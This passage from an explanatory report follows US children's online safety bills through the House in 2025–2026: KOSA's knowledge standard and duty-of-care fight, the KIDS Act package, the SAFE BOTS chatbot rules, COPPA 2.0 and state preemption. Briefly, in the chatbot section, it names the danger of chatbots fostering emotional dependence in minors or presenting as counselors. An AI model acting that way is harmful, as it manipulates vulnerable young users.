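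Castor supported KOSA again in June 2026. Pallone credited her, Bilirakis, Brett Guthrie and himself with negotiating the bipartisan package. The new KOSA restored the control over recommendations, added the messaging controls, tightened the test of when a company knows that a user is a minor, and allowed states to pass stronger laws. But it kept the four categories of harm and narrowed the one on violence to threats serious enough to affect a major part of a child's life. It also stated that the section on harms does not impose a duty of care. Castor urged the House to vote yes, promised to keep pressing for stronger protections, and said she hoped the Senate would adopt "a very strong bill."

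### What counts as knowing a user's age

The 14-year-old in the example gave her real birth date, but many children lie about their age. Whether KOSA would protect them depends largely on its knowledge standard, which determines when a company counts as knowing that a user is a minor.

The April 2024 bill held the largest companies responsible if they "should have known" a user was a minor, mid-sized ones if they acted in "willful disregard" of that fact, and the rest only if they actually knew. In December 2025, Bilirakis's text applied "willful disregard" to every platform, which loosened the standard for the largest companies and tightened it for the smallest. The June 2026 text applies "should have known" to all platforms.

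According to the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026), courts would probably require a regulator alleging willful disregard to show that the company believed there was a high probability that the user was a minor and deliberately avoided finding out. Under "should have known", the regulator would probably have to show only that a reasonably diligent company would have learned that the user was a minor.

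Suppose the girl had claimed to be 19. She lists her middle school in her profile, posts about eighth grade, and mostly follows classmates whose ages the company knows. Nobody at the company has looked at her account. Under the December text, a regulator would probably lose, because no one suspected she was younger or avoided checking. Under the June text, the regulator could argue that a diligent company would have inferred from this information that she was younger. If the regulator won, the company would have had to give her the safeguards despite her false birth date. But if employees had flagged her account as a child's and a manager had told them not to investigate, the company would probably be responsible under either text.

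The Senate's current bill instead uses the phrase "knowledge fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances", which would probably lead to the same result in the girl's case. It would also direct the FTC to issue guidance on the test, with examples. The House bill would not, so companies would have to decide for themselves how many clues were enough.

By its own terms, the House KOSA does not require age verification, and the KIDS Act does not require companies to collect age information that they do not already collect in the normal course of business. But a company worried about being sued might still check everyone's age. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned that incentives to verify age would endanger the privacy of adults as well as children, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Advances Bipartisan Kids' Online Safety Bill, But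 Senate Showdown Looms* (2026). The stricter test protects more children who lie about their age, but gives companies more reason to demand identification from everyone else.

### Reasonable policies or a duty of care

The House and Senate bills both require companies to act reasonably, but they apply that standard to different things. Under the House bill, a regulator would have to prove that a platform lacked reasonable policies on one of the four kinds of harm the bill covers, or that it failed to maintain or enforce them. The regulator could examine the platform's written rules, the number of moderators, and what happened after users reported drug dealers. What counts as reasonable would depend on the platform's size and complexity. A company that enforced reasonable policies could comply even if a dealer reached a child.

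The Senate's duty of care applies to the product itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026) compares the House text with the bill that the Senate Commerce Committee approved on August 5. Under the Senate bill, a regulator would have to show that a company failed to exercise reasonable care to prevent and mitigate a listed harm when creating or running a design feature. In the drug dealer's case, the regulator could ask whether the platform had recommended the girl's account to strangers and whether a safer design was available. The company's internal research would probably be central evidence.

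The Senate version also lists more harms, including eating disorders, suicidal behavior, substance use disorders and compulsive use, as well as depression and anxiety if they have clinically diagnosable symptoms and are related to compulsive use. If a platform's recommendations led the girl from exercise videos to extreme dieting and she developed an eating disorder, a regulator could challenge the design of the recommendation system. The regulator would still have to show that the company had been careless, which could be difficult when illnesses have many causes.

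The House duty would not cover that case, because eating disorders are not among its four harms. A regulator could check whether the platform had given the girl the required controls over recommendations and compulsive features. If it had, KOSA would offer little basis for challenging the recommendations themselves. The House bill relies more on teenagers and parents using those controls, while a duty of care could require the company to change a harmful feature for everyone.

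### Too weak, or built to survive in court

Supporters of a duty of care say that this difference is the whole purpose of the law. In its *House KOSA Bill Memo* (2024), the advocacy group Common Sense Media argued that Congress had to force companies to change features that maximize engagement, because parents were bearing the burden alone. Marsha Blackburn, one of the Senate bill's two lead sponsors, said that without a duty of care companies would keep putting profit ahead of children's safety. The other lead sponsor, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, called the House text "toothless" and said it was dead in the Senate. The Record reported that 76 senators had supported including a duty of care.

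House Republicans responded that a stronger law might never take effect. At a hearing on December 2, 2025, Guthrie said that "a law that gets struck down protects no one", and Bilirakis urged critics not to "mistake durability for weakness", The Verge reported. Parents who had lost children attended, including Deb Schmill, whose daughter died of fentanyl poisoning after getting drugs through social media. Many of the bill's original supporters remained concerned.

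Requiring platforms to prevent depression or eating disorders carries a constitutional risk, because they might remove lawful posts about those subjects, including posts that help people recover. Sieff, Kumar and colleagues, whose law firm has brought many of the challenges to state laws, wrote in *Wave of Federal "Online Safety" Legislation Hits Congress* (2026) that duty-of-care and design mandates on online platforms had consistently failed in court. The four harms in the House bill mostly involve crimes or products that minors cannot legally buy, so rules against them are less likely to suppress protected speech.

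But courts do not treat every design rule as a restriction on speech. The Congressional Research Service notes that they have not applied heightened First Amendment review to some limits on platform features. Guthrie's argument also leaves out severability clauses, which direct courts to keep the rest of a law in force if they strike down one part. Bilirakis's 2024 bill had such a clause, and so does the KIDS Act. Congress could include a duty of care, and if courts struck it down but followed the clause, the default settings and audits would remain in force. The House also accepted a constitutional risk by adopting the "should have known" standard, since judges have struck down some state laws that made young people prove their age to use social media.

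Bilirakis has said little publicly about why he dropped the duty of care he proposed in 2024, and his remark about durability is his clearest explanation. At the December markup he called the new version a strong proposal with "concrete safeguards and obligations", said no single bill was a complete solution, and spoke of McKenna Brown, a 16-year-old from his district who died after relentless online bullying. The 2024 bill had included cyberbullying among the harms the largest companies had to prevent, while the new version covered threats of violence but not bullying in general.

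Bilirakis may also have faced resistance within his own party. *Gus Bilirakis Reintroduces Kids Online Safety Act* (Bakich, 2025) reports that several Republican lawmakers told a Florida news site they wanted to protect children but were wary of giving the federal government more power. Bilirakis did not give that as a reason.

On the House floor in June 2026, Bilirakis said that KOSA focused on risks such as sexual exploitation, drug and alcohol abuse, eating disorders and self-harm content. The bill would require platforms to have policies to address four harms, which include the first two of these risks but not eating disorders or self-harm. Its controls over recommendations and compulsive features might still reduce a child's exposure to such content.

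## The wider children's safety package, AI chatbots and state law

KOSA is one part of the KIDS Act, the package the House passed in June 2026. The other parts deal with AI chatbots, online games, children's data and pornography sites. Bilirakis's subcommittee considered 19 children's safety bills at a hearing on December 2, 2025, where he argued that none of them would be enough alone. He said the bills "complement and reinforce one another" (The Washington Times, 2025).

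KOSA's limits support that argument, because it covers only platforms that exist primarily for sharing user-generated content. If a 14-year-old boy closes Instagram and starts talking to a chatbot or to strangers in an online game, KOSA would probably no longer protect him.

Combining bills into a package also helps to win votes, because more members have a reason to want it passed. Brett Guthrie, who sponsored the combined bill, told the House that it contained 13 members' priorities. In December, Lori Trahan warned colleagues not to mistake the number of bills for progress and complained that the bills did little about platform design or privacy, according to the transcript published by Hendrix.

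### Games, data and age checks

The part on games applies to online stores, console networks and similar services that offer games in which players can communicate. These services would have to let parents limit whom a player under 17 can talk to. The strictest setting would be on by default, and only a parent could loosen it. KOSA, by contrast, lets teenagers loosen their own settings on social media. Players and parents would also get tools to limit spending and playing time.

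COPPA 2.0 would update the 1998 children's privacy law, which requires a parent's consent before a company collects data from a child under 13. The new version would raise that age to 14 and let teenagers from 14 to 17 give or refuse consent themselves. Companies could collect only data that fits the service a young person is using, and keep it only as long as they reasonably need it. Parents and teenagers could have the data corrected or deleted.

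Companies could no longer use a minor's personal data to target advertising. They could still choose ads based on a page's content, such as a shoe ad on a page about running. Separately, data brokers that knowingly sell minors' data would have to register with the FTC, which could charge them at least $22,500 a year. Frank Pallone's original bill would have banned brokers from selling minors' data.

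The SCREEN Act is the only part of the package that expressly requires age checks. It covers websites where more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors. These sites would have to use technology to judge whether a visitor is probably a minor, and could not simply ask visitors to confirm that they are adults. They could choose their method and would not have to demand government identification.

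The parts of the package use different age limits. A 13-year-old is a teenager under KOSA but a child under COPPA 2.0. A 17-year-old would get the new data protections but not the chatbot rules, which stop at 16.

### What chatbot companies would have to do

Representative Erin Houchin sponsored the SAFE BOTS Act, the part of the package on chatbots. The version in the Congressional Record covers AI systems marketed to consumers that converse in ordinary language, such as ChatGPT and Character.AI. A company would not become a chatbot provider merely because its website has a chat function "incidental" to the site's main purpose, so an airline's customer service assistant would probably fall outside the act. Whether the act would cover a chatbot inside a social media app is less clear. The app's owner could argue that the chatbot is incidental because people come mainly to see posts from friends,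 even if some teenagers spend hours talking to it.

The duties would apply when a company knows, or should have known, that a user is under 17. The company would have to tell the user that the chatbot is an AI system and not a person, both at the start of their first interaction and whenever the user asks. The chatbot could not claim to be a licensed professional, such as a doctor or therapist. This ban is narrow, because a chatbot could still discuss a teenager's depression at length, and might present itself as a counselor, as long as it did not claim to have a license.

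If a minor brings up suicide or suicidal thoughts, the company would have to provide information about a crisis hotline. The text does not mention other forms of self-harm, so a girl who wrote about cutting herself without mentioning suicide might not trigger the requirement.

Companies would also need reasonable policies to ensure that a chatbot advises a minor to take a break after three hours of uninterrupted conversation. Other policies would have to address sexual exploitation and the promotion of gambling, drugs, tobacco and alcohol. The act defines sexual exploitation by reference to federal crimes such as enticing a minor into illegal sexual activity, so the definition may not cover sexual role-play in text.

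California's law on companion chatbots, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, overlaps a good deal with the federal act but goes further. Like the federal act, it requires companies to tell known minors that they are talking to AI and to remind them every three hours to take a break. But it also requires companies to publish details of a protocol for preventing their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, which must protect adults as well as minors. Companies will have to report to the state each year on how often they refer users to crisis services, and people harmed by a violation can sue for damages.

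The SAFE BOTS Act contains none of these additional requirements. It also gives parents no controls over chatbots, although Pallone told the House that the package required parental tools across social media, games and chatbots. Unlike California's law, it applies to general assistants as well as companion chatbots and bars chatbots from falsely claiming to hold a professional license.

Neither law directly prohibits a chatbot from encouraging a child to become emotionally dependent on it, the danger Amba Kak described to Bilirakis's subcommittee in May 2025. The KIDS Act would instead fund a four-year National Institutes of Health study of chatbots and minors' mental health, including loneliness and social isolation. The FTC would produce educational material on chatbots for families and schools.

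Bilirakis's views on chatbots and minors are hard to establish. He brought Houchin's bill before his subcommittee, but he did not mention chatbots in his opening statement at the December markup or in his speech on the House floor. His statement after the vote, in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Leaders Celebrate House Passage of KIDS Act* (2026), was about social media posts, compulsive use and parental controls. He came closest to the subject at the markup, when he promised to "future proof" the legislation as new technologies emerge.

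### From a ceiling to a floor

The biggest change to the package between December and June concerned state law. Houchin's bill and the December version of KOSA would both have set federal ceilings. Houchin's bill, as reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *SAFE BOTs Act* (2025), would have barred states from enforcing any law that "covers a matter" in its rules on professional claims, disclosures and company policies. KOSA's clause was broader and would have preempted state laws that relate to the federal one.

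The June text has a single preemption clause for the whole package. The clause preempts a state law only to the extent that the law conflicts with the federal one, preserves state contract, tort and product liability law, and allows states to give minors greater protection. COPPA 2.0 would add the same terms to the 1998 privacy law.

The House KOSA lets parents change a child's social media privacy settings only if the child is under 13. A state law giving parents the same power over a 15-year-old's settings would almost certainly have fallen under the December clause, because it relates to parental controls, which KOSA regulates.

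The law would probably survive under the June clause, because a platform could comply with both laws by giving parents the extra control. The Congressional Research Service concludes that a similar law "may be enforceable". A platform could still argue that letting a parent override a 15-year-old's choices is not greater protection. Pallone himself had warned in December that full parental access could endanger teenagers in abusive homes. But the platform would also have to show a conflict with the federal law, which would be difficult. A state law that barred game companies from limiting purchases would conflict with the KIDS Act, because companies could not obey it and also provide the spending controls the Act requires.

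The December clause would have preempted the disclosures and break reminders that California's chatbot law requires for minors, because the federal bill covered the same matters. The federal bill had no rules for adults, so California could plausibly have kept enforcing its protections for them. Children in California might therefore have ended up with fewer protections from chatbots than adults. The June clause would leave the state's law in place.

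Supporters of the ceiling made two main arguments at the December 2 hearing. Jay Obernolte said that once Congress had balanced the competing interests, it made no sense to let each state strike a different balance, and he repeated his point that varying rules favor large companies. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, said a national rule would give every child the same protection. Houchin, whose own bill set a ceiling, argued for a floor when she said she wanted states to be nimble but not to fall below the federal standard.

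Pallone and Jan Schakowsky answered that states should be free to do more. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology testified that states were "light-years ahead" of Congress in regulating chatbots. She and Joel Thayer of the Digital Progress Institute, a think tank, suggested that Congress preempt only conflicting state laws, which is roughly the approach in the June text.

Thayer did not object to preemption in principle. In a 2026 opinion article, *Understanding the Debate Over Online Child Safety*, he described it as a bargain in which broader preemption requires broader federal protection. By that test, the December chatbot bill was a poor deal for states because it would have taken away their power to regulate the subject in return for a few disclosures, a hotline number and some company policies.

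But a floor does not solve the problem Obernolte raised. Pillsbury, a law firm that advises technology companies, warned clients not to expect a single national standard from the June text. They would still have to follow the laws of California, New York, Maryland and other states. A small chatbot company would have federal duties in addition to its existing state ones.

The clause on tort law matters most to families already in court. Pallone had warned in December that the original bills could stop bereaved parents from suing. He told the House in June that the new text was meant to let lawsuits against social media and chatbot companies continue, including those based on a state duty of care. Some critics remained worried. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reports that Mary Graw Leary, a law professor at Catholic University, said the bill would still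 shield companies. The text does not give companies immunity. A company could tell a jury that it acted reasonably because it followed the federal rules, but the jury would not have to agree.

### How the package passed the House

The subcommittee advanced 18 bills at its markup on December 11, 2025. COPPA 2.0, like KOSA, passed on a party-line vote. Some smaller bills had bipartisan support, including those on games and on market research involving minors.

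On March 5, 2026, the full committee took up Guthrie's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7757* (2026), which combined 12 of those bills. The committee approved the package with only Republican votes. The text still used the weaker "willful disregard" knowledge standard. AAJ (2026), an association of trial lawyers, objected that this standard conflicted with state laws that apply a "should have known" test.

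The committee put off COPPA 2.0 that month because Guthrie and Pallone were making progress on a bipartisan version. The Senate had just passed its own version unanimously.

In the June 22 agreement between Guthrie and Pallone, Democrats got a federal floor, the stricter knowledge standard in most of the package, COPPA 2.0 and the data broker registry. Republicans kept the duty of care out of KOSA. Bernard (2026) noted in *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children’s Online Safety Legislation Passes the House* that the Republican majority was very thin, which gave Guthrie a reason to seek Democratic votes in case technology companies lobbied against the bill.

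The package left out several of the December bills, including the App Store Accountability Act, which would make app stores check users' ages, and Sammy's Law, which would let parents use outside software that alerts them to dangers on their children's accounts.

The House passed the KIDS Act on June 29 by 267 votes to 117. Its leaders brought the bill up under suspension of the rules, a fast procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes, allows no amendments from the floor and requires a two-thirds majority. The bill received 11 more votes than it needed. Bilirakis spoke in favor and thanked Pallone and Kathy Castor for working with him. In the speech, he did not discuss preemption or explain why he accepted a federal minimum that states can exceed, after his own KOSA had proposed to bar stricter state laws.

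### Free speech and age checks

Bilirakis argued in December that his bill would survive in court because it focused on "design features rather than protected speech". Carolyn Iodice of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, rejected that distinction when the package passed. She said the government could pursue people who use a service to cause harm but could not redesign the places where people speak.

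Courts are unlikely to accept either position for the whole package. The Congressional Research Service explains that the constitutional test depends on what each provision does. A limit on infinite scrolling applies whatever the posts are about, so it is easier to defend. A rule that singles out particular content is harder to defend, although courts give legislators more room to regulate commercial speech such as advertising.

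Courts also tend to uphold requirements that a business disclose plain facts about its own product. The rule requiring chatbots to say they are AI is therefore probably one of the most likely in the package to survive a court challenge. The hotline requirement is harder to classify, because it makes a company provide information about something other than its product.

The objections to age checks are more practical. The Supreme Court has upheld a Texas law much like the SCREEN Act, so the rules for pornography sites have a good chance of surviving in court. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, was more concerned about the rest of the package. He expected the "should have known" test to push companies into checking everyone's age, probably with identity documents or face scans. In *The House Passed The KIDS Act*, his colleague McKinney (2026) urged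 the Senate to reject what she called an attempt to control Americans' browsing and private messages.

Supporters can point to a clause that forbids officials from enforcing the act based on the viewpoint someone expresses. A company could cite the clause that does not require it to collect new information about age, and argue that it should be judged only on the information it already had.

That defense may be less useful to chatbot companies than to other companies. People tell chatbots a lot about themselves, and a boy who asks for help with his eighth-grade homework gives a strong clue to his age. A company might have to analyze private conversations for such clues or ask every user for proof of age. Either would reduce users' privacy, and the bill leaves the choice to the company.

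### The Senate

In the Senate, KOSA's lead sponsors, Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal, opposed the House package because it lacked a duty of care. So did Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. After the House vote, Bernard cited a Politico report that the bill's prospects in the Senate were "dim".

Hagen (2026) reported in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* that the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved its own version of KOSA on August 5 and sent it to the Senate floor. It was one of four children's safety proposals the committee advanced that day. According to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, the proposals also dealt with AI chatbots and would probably clash with the House package.

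Neither the KIDS Act nor the Senate's KOSA appears to have received a Senate floor vote by early December 2026. Even if the Senate passed its own bill, the House would have to accept that text or negotiate a common one with the Senate before the current Congress ends in early January.

COPPA 2.0 has come closest to agreement. Both chambers have passed a version, and the House's "should have known" test is now similar to the Senate's. The House could in theory pass the Senate's bill and send it to the president without settling the dispute over KOSA.
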